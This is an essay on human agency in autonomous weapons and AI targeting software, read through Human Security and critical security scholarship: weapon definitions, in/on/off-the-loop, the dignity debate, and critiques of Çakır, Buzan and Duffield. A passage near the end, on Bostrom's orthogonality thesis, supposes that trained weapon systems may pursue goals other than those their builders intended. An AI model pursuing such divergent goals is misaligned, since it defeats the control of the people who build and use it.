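# Human agency and autonomous weapons in Human Security and critical security studies

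## Autonomous weapons, security studies and the meanings of agency

Human agency is the capacity to make choices and act to affect outcomes. Two kinds of technology that armed forces already use have made it harder to say whose choices led to deaths in war. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An AI decision-support system analyses data and suggests targets or actions, but leaves formal approval to a person. Security scholars disagree about what people still do when a machine has done much of the finding and aiming. They also disagree about which people to study, such as the officer using the system or a family living next to the target.

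### Weapons that select and software that suggests

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same way, as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition expressly includes weapons that can fire without any action by the operator, even if the operator is watching and can override them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A fairly crude radar-guided gun can therefore be an autonomous weapon, while a missile with superb navigation is not one if its crew chose the target.

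Governments have spent more than a decade working on an international definition of autonomous weapons, in a group of experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particularly harmful arms. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of the target beforehand. The word "identify" caused one of the longer disputes, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records; an earlier draft had only "select and engage". Each added verb narrows the class, and if a weapon must perform all three tasks to qualify, one that selects among objects a person has already identified may fall outside the definition.

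The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair's account at a preparatory meeting, which the United Nations transcribed in *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, in a session the United Nations also transcribed, the chair put some understandings on record. One was that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by the attacking personnel, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets from which the system chooses. A missile programmed to hunt for any tank in a valley counts as autonomous, but one that a crew sends at an armoured column they have found apparently does not, even though it picks the vehicle within that column.

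None of this has produced a treaty or a settled vocabulary. ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the review conference in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. Bareis and Bächle argue in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that weapons completely beyond human control remain largely a conceptual possibility, and that imagination fills the gaps the definitions leave. Their warning is fair, but it concerns much more extreme machines than those the US and UN wordings describe.

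*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) distinguishes three uses of decision-support software: descriptive (collecting and displaying data from many sensors), predictive (finding patterns and estimating what will happen next) and prescriptive (recommending a course of action). A well-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which displays such data on a digital map. US forces use it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Software of this kind does not fire weapons, and on paper, at least, a person always decides whether to act on its suggestions.

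### In, on and off the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe that person's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. As Bode explains the terms, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire until an operator authorises it, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list. With a human on the loop, the system detects targets and fires by itself, while the operator supervises and may have only a short time to veto an attack. With the human off the loop, nobody takes part in or oversees how targets are identified, tracked and attacked.

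The boundaries between in, on and off the loop are less firm than these terms suggest. Bode uses "autonomous weapon system" for the off-the-loop arrangement, whereas the US definition also includes on-the-loop weapons. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, treats the difference between on and off the loop as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that a commander can switch on, to shoot anything moving within an area, and switch off. According to the entry, the switch does not put a human on the loop, because the gun, once running, both selects and engages targets. It places the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome in the same category because people may be able to intervene but react far more slowly than the machine. US policy has avoided the loop vocabulary. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think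 tank CSIS, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy. The Department of Defense instead requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves open how much is appropriate.

The line between an autonomous weapon and a support system blurs in the same way when operators have only seconds to approve an attack. Suppose two air-defence batteries have identical radar and software, but one fires unless its operator objects within ten seconds, while the other fires only if its operator agrees within ten seconds. Under the US definition, only the first is autonomous. But if neither operator can learn anything in ten seconds beyond what is on the screen, and both nearly always go along with it, the two batteries will shoot at nearly the same things. A real difference remains when the operator freezes, because the battery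 that needs approval then holds its fire. Bode reports that operators of various existing air-defence systems may have only seconds to authorise force, and concludes that this is too little time for any critical assessment of the target.

A change of settings can also make a weapon autonomous. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target, usually need an operator's approval, but Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces use some that complete the last stage of the attack without it. The UN chair's test of capability handles these munitions well because it is based on what a weapon can do. It does not address software that cannot fire a weapon but makes suggestions that a tired officer approves by the dozen.

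Such software now operates at great scale. In the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US forces hit 1,000 targets, with AI tools helping to manage the data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone spent approving each target, because many teams work in parallel and planners can prepare targets long before a war, but it does show why some people want to broaden the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the AI-enabled "kill chain", the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. In Congress, the House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons directive to mission planning, which one analyst quoted in Air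 & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change".

### The targeting process and the people in it

Approval is one moment in a much longer sequence. The targeting process runs from setting military aims to reviewing the result of an attack, and although armed forces number the stages differently, the work comes to this:

1. Setting aims. Political leaders decide whether to use force, for what purpose and within what limits. Commanders turn those decisions into military objectives.
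2. Finding targets. Intelligence analysts search images, intercepted signals and reports for people, places and equipment whose destruction would serve the objectives. Decision-support software does most of its work here.
3. Checking them. Analysts confirm that the target is what they think it is. Military lawyers advise on whether it is a lawful target, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive beside the military advantage, and what precautions the attackers must take.
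4. Deciding. A commander approves the target, rejects it or asks for more information, and assigns a unit and a weapon.
5. Attacking. An operator, who may be a pilot, a drone crew member or a soldier at a missile console, carries out the strike and may be the last person able to call it off.
6. Reviewing. Analysts estimate the damage, investigators look into suspected mistakes, and commanders decide whether to strike again.

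Steps two and three matter more than their place in the middle suggests. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on developing targets correctly and warns that errors at this stage can cause horrific civilian casualties. Doctrine also separates deliberate targeting, which planners prepare in advance, from dynamic targeting, which is directed at targets that emerge during an operation. The US Air Force's *3-60 Summary of Key Changes* lists the two as distinct subjects. Dynamic targeting still requires all six steps, but the middle ones may take only minutes.

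Before the sequence begins, data labellers mark up the images used to train a system to tell a rocket launcher from a farm lorry. Engineers decide, among other things, how confident the software must be before it shows an analyst a possible target. Consider an invented district with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. Software that detects 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles will produce 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so more than two thirds of the alerts will be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more launchers. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes a choice about risk to soldiers and civilians, possibly years before the war and without thinking of it in those terms. Bode favours examining a system's whole lifecycle, from research and testing to use, review and retirement, because focusing on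 the last human in the loop draws attention away from these earlier decisions.

The person targeted and the bystanders enter the process as data, such as a face, a phone's location, a pattern of journeys or an estimate of how many people sleep in a building. They also act, by fleeing, hiding, fighting back or surrendering. The law forbids attacking someone who is surrendering, but that protection depends on a person or system on the attacking side being able to recognise the surrender.

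### What security studies asks

Security studies developed around states and their wars, and traditionally treated the state as both the actor and the thing to be protected. Critical scholars separate these roles. The textbook chapter *Critical Interventions* distinguishes the acting subject, which produces security or insecurity, from the referent object, which a policy is supposed to make secure. A further question is who is affected. In a drone campaign abroad, the state acts, its citizens at home are the referent object, and villagers under the flight path live with the consequences, though they may be neither part of the threat nor among the people the campaign protects.

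Human Security, which the UN Development Programme launched in 1994, puts the safety of people before that of states. It takes the individual as its referent object and considers threats such as hunger and disease alongside armed attack. Critical security studies is a broader family of approaches that question whose security counts, who defines threats and whom security policy harms. Terrenas (2019), in *Security as Emancipation*, traces it to scholars dissatisfied with the traditional field, who wanted to expose the assumptions behind existing security practices and explore how people might remake them. Terrenas includes Human Security in this family. Others are wary of including it because governments and international agencies adopted it so readily.

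The main strands of critical security studies differ in what they examine. Emancipatory writers, following Ken Booth, understand security as freeing people from constraints that stop them living as they would choose, and begin with what Terrenas calls "real people in real places". The Copenhagen School studies "securitization", in which a speaker with authority presents something as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and normally unacceptable measures become possible. The Paris School focuses less on speeches than on the daily routines of police, border guards and intelligence officers, whose databases and working habits determine who counts as dangerous.

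Feminist scholars ask how ideas about men and women shape who is seen as a protector, a fighter or a victim, and they study experiences of insecurity that states overlook. Poststructuralists examine how language and images create identities for "us" and the enemy that make violence look necessary. Postcolonial scholars trace how empire and racial hierarchy still influence whose deaths cause alarm and whose knowledge of war counts as expertise. Many scholars work in more than one of these schools. Terrenas also describes a recent movement from these schools towards "turns", including a practice turn, which studies what people habitually do, and a posthuman turn, which studies objects and technologies as well as people.

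### Four senses of agency

Writers in all these strands use the word "agency", often with different meanings. In the causal sense, to have agency is to make a difference to what happens. In a second sense, it is to make a choice, deciding for reasons when one could have done otherwise. *Critical Interventions* draws roughly this distinction by calling the capacity to act "agency" and the mastery of one's own actions "subjecthood". A third sense is moral answerability, which makes a person a proper target of blame, praise or a demand for explanation. The fourth is political voice, a say in whether and how force is used.

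An imagined strike shows how the meanings of agency differ. An on-the-loop weapon destroys a lorry that turns out to have been carrying water. Two years earlier, a data labeller in a country at peace had tagged several hundred water tankers as fuel tankers. She helped to cause the driver's death, but she did not choose it, hardly anyone would blame her, and she has no voice in the war. The weapon's operator saw the mistake and pressed "abort" one second too late to divert the missile, so he made the right choice but it had no effect. The general in command was asleep, but will have to answer to the inquiry. A voter in the attacking country has some small say in whether the campaign continues, but did nothing to bring about this strike. The driver chose his route that morning, and unknowingly helped to cause his own death because the route made the lorry a closer match to the pattern in the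 software.

Many arguments about autonomous weapons shift from one of these senses of agency to another. If software changed which lorry blew up, it had agency in the causal sense, but that does not settle whether it can deserve blame. The UN experts' draft states that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" and that the law binds states and individuals. But a rule about who is responsible does not establish that those people had a real choice. An operator with ten seconds to decide may be blamed for a decision over which she had little control.

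Positions in the literature differ on where agency lies and whose agency matters. Agency may belong to individual people, who keep or lose it as machines take over tasks. It may instead arise from people and machines working together, which is the idea of distributed agency. Or the routines of armed forces and their suppliers may largely determine what any individual can do. On the question of whose agency matters, debates about human control concentrate on operators and commanders. A scholar can have a subtle theory of the operator's judgement while treating the people the weapons threaten only as potential casualties. Human Security starts with those people, but mainly as people in need of protection.

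## Human Security: civilians to protect, and the question of those who fight

When the Cold War ended, governments began to discuss what to do with the money they no longer needed for arms. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) took this opportunity to ask what security was for. Its *Human Development Report 1994* equated security with people rather than territories, and with development rather than arms. In its best-known line, the report states that "human security is not a concern with weapons" but with human life and dignity.

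### Protection, empowerment and solidarity

That line is about what counts as being secure. By the 1994 standard, a state that doubles its stock of tanks while its people go hungry has not made them safer. UNDP hoped to turn military budgets into a "peace dividend" for development. It treated weapons as an expense and a danger, but gave the people who use them no particular place in its argument. The Commission on Global Governance, a group of senior political figures, summarised the new idea in *Promoting Security*, a chapter of its report. The commission noted that Human Security included protection from sudden, harmful disruptions of daily life as well as safety from chronic threats. Both an air raid and the closure of a factory fit that description of disruption.

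The 2003 report of the Commission on Human Security, led by Sadako Ogata, a former head of the UN refugee agency, and the economist Amartya Sen, distinguished protection from empowerment. Protection means that states, international agencies, charities and companies shield people from dangers. Empowerment enables people to "develop their resilience to difficult conditions". For example, officials in a town under bombardment can protect residents with a siren, and empower them by training them to run their own shelters and letting them decide where the shelters go.

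UN member states agreed on a common understanding of Human Security in the UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security* (2012). They agreed that it calls for preventive, people-centred responses that strengthen "the protection and empowerment of all people and all communities", that it "does not entail the threat or the use of force", and that it does not replace state security. They also distinguished it from the responsibility to protect, the doctrine under which other states may act, by force as a last resort, when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. These provisions responded to widespread suspicion of the concept. The United Nations reported that, in the assembly's debate that year, several speakers insisted that the concept must never include force, and many wanted no link with the responsibility to protect. The Secretary-General restated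 the whole understanding in the United Nations report *Human security* (2024).

The clause on force restricts what governments may do in the name of Human Security. It does not stop anyone from studying force, and soldiers are presumably among "all people". Still, the resolution is of little help in understanding how officers choose targets. It gives roles to governments, international and regional organisations and civil society, but not to those who fight.

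UNDP's *2022 Special Report on Human Security* added solidarity to protection and empowerment. Solidarity here means a commitment to work together on threats, such as pandemics and climate change, that connect people who will never meet. The report also put agency at the centre of the framework. UNDP defines agency as "the ability to hold values and make commitments", whether or not these benefit the person, and to act on them in one's own choices or in collective decisions. The idea comes from Sen, who describes an agent as "someone who acts and brings about change" and says we can judge her achievements by her own values and objectives.

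This sense of agency is narrower than the general one because it ties action to a person's values. A nurse who stays in a besieged town because she thinks she ought to is worse off for it, but she exercises agency. Her cousin in a well-run refugee camp may have food, medicine and safety but no say in anything. UNDP objects that policymakers who measure only wellbeing would count the cousin as a success and miss his lack of agency. It values agency partly for its own sake and partly because protection works better and has more legitimacy when the people concerned help to design it. Of the senses of agency that scholars use, this is the one that joins choice to political voice, and it has little to do with who should be held responsible for a death.

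Nothing in this definition of agency excludes soldiers. A pilot who volunteers for a dangerous mission out of conviction has agency of this kind, and so does one who refuses to bomb. But UNDP does not apply the idea to soldiers when it discusses war. It wants to help people become "change-agents for peace", and it quotes the political scientist Mary Kaldor's description of civil society as active citizens "who are not involved in fighting". Its discussion of children in armed groups lists forced participation in torture and killings among the harms the children suffer, along with poor nutrition and lost schooling. That is surely right for a child soldier, but an account of an adult officer's part in such acts could not stop at the harm to the officer.

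### Applying the approach to autonomous weapons

Human Security is most useful for understanding what happens around a strike. By a measure UNDP used in its 2022 report, the number of people living within 50 kilometres of a conflict event (an incident in which organised armed force killed at least one person) rose from about 555 million in 1990 to almost 1.2 billion in 2020, or 15 per cent of humanity. Most of these people will never be hit, but people who fear violence travel less, avoid public places and withdraw from community life. UNDP counts this as a loss of agency as well as wellbeing.

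The report also describes Everyday Peace Indicators, a project whose researchers asked 1,500 people in 18 villages in eastern Afghanistan what peace and insecurity looked like locally. Roadblocks were a sign of insecurity, and women and girls in the market were a sign that conflict had eased. An autonomous weapon that circled above such a village for a month without firing might well empty the market, but a military damage assessment would have nothing to record.

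The usual argument about the strike itself starts from the legal principle of distinction, which allows attackers to target combatants but never civilians. Anti-personnel landmines violated this principle, and campaigners won a treaty against them in 1997 by presenting the mine as a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a child. As Rosert and Sauer show in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), opponents of autonomous weapons adopted this argument after seeing it work against mines and, in 2008, against cluster bombs.

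*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) reviews several good reasons to doubt that software can distinguish civilians from combatants. A soldier may recognise that armed insurgents are burying their dead, or that somebody has forced children to carry rifles, but a machine that detects people and guns may not. Under Red Cross guidelines, civilians become lawful targets by taking part in hostilities only if their actions reach a certain threshold of harm, cause that harm directly, and serve one side against the other. Each of these criteria requires interpretation. The law on proportionality raises an easy problem, which is choosing the bomb that will kill the fewest children in a school next to the target, and a hard one, which is deciding whether the target is worth attacking at all, given the school.

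These doubts date from 2019 and earlier, and software now interprets scenes far better than it did then. Rosert and Sauer thought such progress unlikely to go far enough, but they already warned that an argument based on what the weapons cannot do would fail once they could do it. The argument could also lead to a compromise in which armed forces use the weapons only where there are few civilians, such as on the high seas. And it implies that killing combatants with autonomous weapons is acceptable as long as no civilians are harmed, which Rosert and Sauer reject because combatants have dignity too.

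This last point fits Human Security surprisingly well. If the individual is the referent object and "all people" have a claim to dignity, then a conscript has that claim too. Human rights law supports extending this claim to combatants because it protects everyone's life and dignity, whereas the law of war distinguishes people who may be attacked from those who may not.

### Whether death by machine violates dignity

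Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, brought the dignity argument into the UN's discussions in 2013. In Sharkey's reconstruction, Heyns supposes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war at least as well as people do. He argues that they would still make errors for which nobody could be held accountable, and that without human deliberation their choice of targets would be arbitrary. Both would violate the right to life. The weapons would also violate dignity, because the person targeted becomes "an object that has to be destroyed" and has no chance to appeal to an enemy's humanity. Finally, they would harm the people in whose name the attack is made, who would lose the opportunity to make a moral decision.

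Rosert and Sauer similarly argue that a machine reduces its victim to a data point and does not understand what it means to take a life. They reject the objection that death is the same whoever does the killing, because the manner of death matters to the person dying, who has a right to be recognized as a human being. They think it matters even more to the society that kills, which may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms if no soldier has the death on their conscience. They also expect the argument to work politically, citing surveys in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI. Such surveys can support that expectation without showing that the argument is sound.

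Philosophers have raised many objections to the appeal to dignity. Sharkey gives most space to Dieter Birnbacher, who complains that people use "dignity" as a name for the whole of morality or to express disgust. Birnbacher prefers a short list of basic rights, including the rights not to suffer severe humiliation and not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. On this view, autonomous weapons can violate civilians' dignity by keeping them in constant dread, but so can missiles and remotely piloted drones. Birnbacher is less troubled about combatants, who know what war involves and may have been able to opt out. This is hard to accept in the case of conscripts. Another critic, Adam Saxton, observes that war in general sacrifices people to military objectives, and that a weapon's autonomy alone does not add a further violation.

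The same thought leads to a more direct counterargument. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks only lawful targets, holds its fire when harm to civilians would be excessive, recognises surrender, and causes no more pain than a careful soldier would. The enemy then gets the treatment a responsible combatant owes him. Basic respect in war can hardly demand more, because human soldiers do not give more. An artillery crew firing at a map reference does not see the people it kills or weigh the worth of each life, yet few would call lawful shelling an offence against dignity in Heyns's sense.

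A defender of Heyns might say that people sometimes show more restraint than the law requires. Soldiers have spared enemies they could lawfully have shot, because the man was bathing or lighting a cigarette. A machine that follows the rules perfectly will kill him. But the same discretion allows soldiers to kill out of revenge or panic, and a designer could program a weapon to spare bathers. The defender then has to argue that mercy counts only if it comes from someone who understands what he is sparing. Sharkey questions whether a machine could follow the law of war at all. In her view, following it requires moral agents with empathy and a real understanding of social behaviour, and she doubts that machines will ever qualify. She may be right, but the counterargument is about conduct. If a machine without empathy behaved as the law requires, she would need a further reason to say that it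 had failed to respect anyone.

Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways but are not unique in doing so, and that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone. She discusses a report for Germany's Böll Foundation that separates the rights of the person killed from the duties of whoever does the killing. Her conclusion seems right about those rights, but the argument from duties is stronger. If taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgement, then people who leave the decision to a machine fail in their duty, even if the machine behaves perfectly.

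The argument from duties also requires an account of what a person must know and consider before a killing counts as that person's decision, though its supporters do not always draw this conclusion. Rosert and Sauer want life-and-death decisions "made by humans only". An officer who approves forty suggested targets in an hour meets that requirement, but he too may be dealing with data points, and the people on his list have no better chance of appealing to his humanity. Human Security supplied the concern for dignity but has no account of what makes a killing a person's decision.

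### Çakır's charge

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Security* (2018), Özge Çakır's master's thesis at Central European University, addresses that gap. It argues that the approach casts people as victims of war and so cannot analyse them as makers of it. The thesis states this complaint more plainly than most of the published literature, although a master's thesis carries no special authority.

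Çakır begins with UNDP's 1994 sentence about weapons. In her reading, UNDP wanted to bring people into a field that had cared only about states, and in doing so it left the military side of security alone. Its followers have since asked what people need protection from, but not what people do in war or how that is changing as weapons take over more of the work. She blames this on Human Security's close connection with development policy, which encourages writers to see a poor and suffering population subjected to someone else's technology.

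Çakır also argues that scholars who wrote about new weapons from this point of view concentrated on drones while autonomy advanced, and with it the possibility that people would drop out of the fighting altogether. These scholars wrote about the surveillance that drones carry out and the unequal risks they create, describing pilots who go home to dinner after a day's killing and villagers who live under constant observation. She objects that this work has absorbed the attention that autonomous weapons needed, though she does not think it worthless.

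The second charge is weaker, and her own footnotes count against it. The writers she lists as approaching war through Human Security include Heyns, whose chapter is about autonomous weapons, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wrote "The case for ethical autonomy in unmanned systems". She even lists Arkin among those who stayed with drones. It is also unclear whether the writers she lists belong together. Arkin wants to build robots that behave better than soldiers, an aim that fits poorly with a school that sees only victims. Some of the work on drones that she describes also concerns the people who kill, including how soldiers learn to distance themselves from an enemy.

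Çakır's premise that critical security scholars commonly favour Human Security has a related problem. Newman (2010) argued in *Critical human security studies* that critical scholars had never seriously engaged with Human Security as a distinct approach. This might have changed by the time Çakır wrote eight years later, but the works she lists do not show it. More likely, she applies the term Human Security to any writing concerned with what weapons do to people.

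Çakır's first charge still holds against the UN's own texts, but it needs a correction because she and UNDP use "agency" differently. She means control over the fighting and the power to cause or lead changes in how wars are fought, while UNDP means people's ability to live by their values and take part in decisions. Since at least 2003, it has been wrong to say that Human Security treats people only as victims. A villager who organises her neighbours, documents a strike and demands an inquiry is the kind of agent the empowerment strand is about. The approach still offers much less on the officer who ordered the strike.

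### Buzan and Duffield

Barry Buzan, a founder of the Copenhagen School, had criticized the concept on different grounds in 2004, calling it "a reductionist, idealistic notion that adds little analytical value". Çakır reports his argument that if the referent object is the individual, or humanity as a whole, the agenda of Human Security hardly differs from that of human rights. Buzan allowed that there might be a moral case for the concept, but argued that security is largely provided and threatened by groups, which an analyst who looks only at individuals will miss.

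The debate on autonomous weapons gives Buzan some support. Heyns bases his case on the rights to life and dignity, and his argument does not need the term Human Security. Sympathisers have also conceded problems with the concept's breadth. *What is human security?*, which itself focuses on protecting individuals, accepts that the broad 1994 version has "limited utility for policy analysis" and has rarely guided research.

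The approach can add a habit of looking at several harms together. A human rights lawyer examining an attack on a power station will ask whether it was lawful. Someone trained in Human Security is more likely to go on to consider the hospital that lost its electricity, the families who left because the hospital closed, and the town that received them. This work is useful, but it does not answer Buzan's complaint, which was about explanation, because it describes the consequences of the attack and not why it happened.

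Çakır draws on Buzan for support because both want more analysis of those who wage war. But his position fits hers awkwardly, because he wants attention to return to collective actors such as states and armies. A study of the Israeli or American military as an institution could fully satisfy him without mentioning what any single officer decided.

Mark Duffield makes a deeper criticism, about what Human Security does in practice. He draws on Michel Foucault's idea of biopolitics, power exercised by managing a population's health, numbers, movements and livelihood. In this view, rich states took up Human Security because it let them govern poor and unstable societies in the name of helping them. Aid keeps people alive and self-reliant where they are, and so keeps disorder and migration away from the donors. Çakır reports that Tara McCormack disagrees. She thinks Western states have paid less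 attention to such societies since the Cold War, now that they no longer need to keep communism out of them.

Duffield's argument makes the 2003 commission's idea of empowerment look worse. Helping people to "develop their resilience to difficult conditions" is good in an earthquake zone. For people whom a foreign power may bomb, resilience could mean an app that warns of strikes, a first-aid course and counselling for the children, all of which help them live with a campaign they had no part in authorising. UNDP would answer that its definition of agency includes collective decisions, and that empowerment without participation falls short of its own standard. That answer would be strong if the participation reached the decisions that matter here. The 2022 report gives European water policy as an example of participation, in which the public and affected groups may help raise a problem, shape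 a plan and carry it out. No armed force offers the residents of an enemy town anything similar when it draws up a target list, and it is hard to imagine one doing so.

Çakır argues that Duffield's account does not help, because it brings Human Security no closer to people as agents on the battlefield. She is right that he has no theory of the soldier, but he does offer a reason why the approach contains so little about soldiers. If its purpose is to administer vulnerable populations abroad, there is no need to examine the donor's own armed forces.

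### Soldiers in the service of Human Security

Newman proposed to reform Human Security from within. He asked why its arguments had made so little impression on critical security studies, and put much of the blame on its mostly uncritical foundations. Human Security scholars wanted to influence policy directly and tended to accept the concepts that policymakers used. He suggested a "critical human security studies" that would keep the concern for individuals while questioning those foundations. Scholars taking this approach to autonomous weapons would presumably ask who profits from them and why governments find them attractive, as well as whom they harm. Newman's proposal broadens the search for the causes of insecurity, but it still treats individuals as those whom security is for and does not describe the people who pull triggers or approve targets.

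Mary Kaldor had gone further well before Çakır wrote. In 2004 a study group she convened presented a plan in Barcelona to Javier Solana, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. It called for a force of 15,000 people, at least a third of them civilians such as police officers, human rights monitors and aid specialists. The force would put human rights first, take its lead from the people it was protecting, and use as little violence as it could. It would keep civilians safe and arrest those who attacked them, rather than set out to defeat an enemy as an ordinary army would.

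This account treats people as agents in war, and it is the best reply to Çakır that Human Security has. Kaldor's soldier behaves more like a police officer, and accepts risk to herself so that others will face less. The account is hard to reconcile with the General Assembly's later insistence that Human Security does not entail force, because Kaldor thought that protecting people would sometimes require force and wanted to change how soldiers used it.

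Kaldor's ideal can support arguments both for and against autonomous weapons. One argument for them, which Sharkey traces to Arkin, is that a robot has no need to preserve itself. It could approach a suspicious car and wait to find out whether the driver meant harm, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot. Kaldor's force could find that attractive. But the force is also supposed to listen to local people, earn their trust and make arrests. Local people might trust it partly because it is ready to share their danger, and a machine that cannot die would not give them that reason.

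Armed forces have since adopted the vocabulary. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a policy on human security in military operations in 2019 and replaced it with a broader one in 2021, and NATO agreed its own approach and guiding principles in 2022. These policies bring together subjects that militaries used to handle separately, including the protection of civilians, sexual violence in conflict, human trafficking, children in armed conflict and cultural property. They also create work for human security advisers on commanders' staffs. An adviser may point out, while planners are still choosing objectives, that a substation on their list supplies a maternity hospital.

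An adviser who does that takes part in a lethal decision, and may change it. But such policies, like Kaldor's plan, set out what people ought to consider. They do not examine whether the adviser has time to check a list that software produced overnight, whether the commander listens to her, or what happens to her objection once the target goes to another unit. Answering those questions would require studying the staff at work. Kaldor comes closest to describing an individual's part in killing, because she asks what kind of person should carry a weapon and whose life that person should put first. But she describes the job as it should be done, and her account does not cover an officer who has never heard of it and approves a strike because the last nine went well.

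### Machine motives as a remedy

Çakır wants to use two ideas from other scholars to reconnect Human Security with war-making. The first, from Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, is that the practices of armed forces shape norms about the use of weapons. The second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that intelligence and final goals vary independently. An extremely capable artificial agent could therefore have a goal that seems absurd to us, such as counting grains of sand. Çakır concludes that researchers should try to understand the motives of artificially intelligent weapons and keep the weapons' goals close to those of the people who build and use them.

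She considers this more feasible than teaching machines to reason morally as humans do, because people create the machines but nobody fully understands how humans reason morally. That inference is doubtful, because engineers do not write a neural network's aims into it directly. They train it by rewarding some results and penalising others, and may discover later that it has learnt to pursue something slightly different from what they intended. Her question is a serious one for such systems, and a general would be wise to ask it before putting one in charge of a weapon.

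It is a poor fit for many existing autonomous weapons. A radar-guided gun that fires at anything fast and incoming has no motives worth investigating, and neither does a loitering munition that compares camera images with a stored profile of an air-defence radar. If the munition hits a weather station, the explanation lies with whoever wrote the profile, whoever accepted the error rate and whoever launched it there, and asking about the munition's motives would overlook them.

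Çakır's remedy is therefore an odd response to her own complaint. She objects that Human Security denies people their agency in war, but she recommends research into the agency of machines. She describes weapons as changing from tools into agents, and people mainly as losing control. The soldiers and engineers in her account are not victims in UNDP's sense, but they have little more of an active role than those victims do.

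Çakır's use of Bode and Huelss is more promising, because it leads back to people. She writes that military institutions determine the final goals an autonomous system will have on the battlefield, so researchers should study what those institutions do. A reader could take up that suggestion without relying on Bostrom, by studying the engineers, procurement officers and commanders whose habits determine what a weapon is for. Çakır acknowledges that she does not work out the details. The method she points to also comes from outside Human Security, from scholars who start from military routines and have no particular commitment to the individual as the one to protect.

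## Emancipatory, feminist and postcolonial views: whose agency counts

Human Security treats the individual as someone to protect, and Çakır complained that it therefore has little to offer on the individual who fights. Welsh School scholars, named for the work of Ken Booth and Richard Wyn Jones at Aberystwyth in Wales, also start from the individual, but they want her to be free to run her own life as well as protected. Feminist and postcolonial scholars also ask who counts as a full human being when armed forces and diplomats discuss autonomous weapons.

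### Security as freedom

Booth's *Security and emancipation* (1991; Spanish translation, *Seguridad y emancipación*, 2013) defines emancipation as freedom from war, as well as from poverty, poor education and political oppression. He called security and emancipation two sides of the same coin. He thought the state could be a means to both, but not the end itself. He pointed out that for millions of people the main threat comes from their own government.

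Booth also complained that his fellow strategists had drawn most of their questions and answers from weapons in the 1980s. Richard Perle, an official in the Reagan administration, called nuclear weapons good if they promoted stability and bad if they reduced it. Almost anyone could accept that test, but Perle then defended every nuclear weapon the administration wanted. Compliance with the law of war is a similar test in the debate on autonomous weapons, and an army that wants a weapon will probably conclude that the weapon complies.

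Barry Buzan objects that international security cannot be reduced to the security of individuals. This objection is somewhat weaker against Booth because the two conceive of the individual differently. Buzan follows Thomas Hobbes in imagining a person without essential ties to others, who threatens and fears them until a state imposes order. Booth's individual has such ties, as a daughter or a neighbour for example, and cannot become secure by making other people insecure. Governments often think instead in terms of the citizen, who can, without contradiction, be made safer by making foreigners less safe.

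Suppose an autonomous sentry gun replaces twenty conscripts at a border post. The citizen clearly gains, since twenty families get their sons back. Hobbes's individual might also accept the gun if it kept order. Booth would also have to count the farmers on the far side who can no longer reach their fields, and the cousins who have stopped visiting.

### Choices built into weapons

In *Security, Strategy, and Critical Theory* (1999), Wyn Jones applied this way of thinking to nuclear weapons and criticised two common views of military technology. On the instrumental view, a weapon is a neutral tool whose effects depend entirely on the people who use it. On the substantivist view, technology follows its own logic and society must adapt, as in Kenneth Waltz's argument that the spread of nuclear weapons would make states behave more cautiously. Wyn Jones preferred the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's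 view that technology is "not a destiny but a scene of struggle". A new technology opens some options and closes others. Which option a society takes depends on who holds power in it, and the choice usually strengthens those who already hold it.

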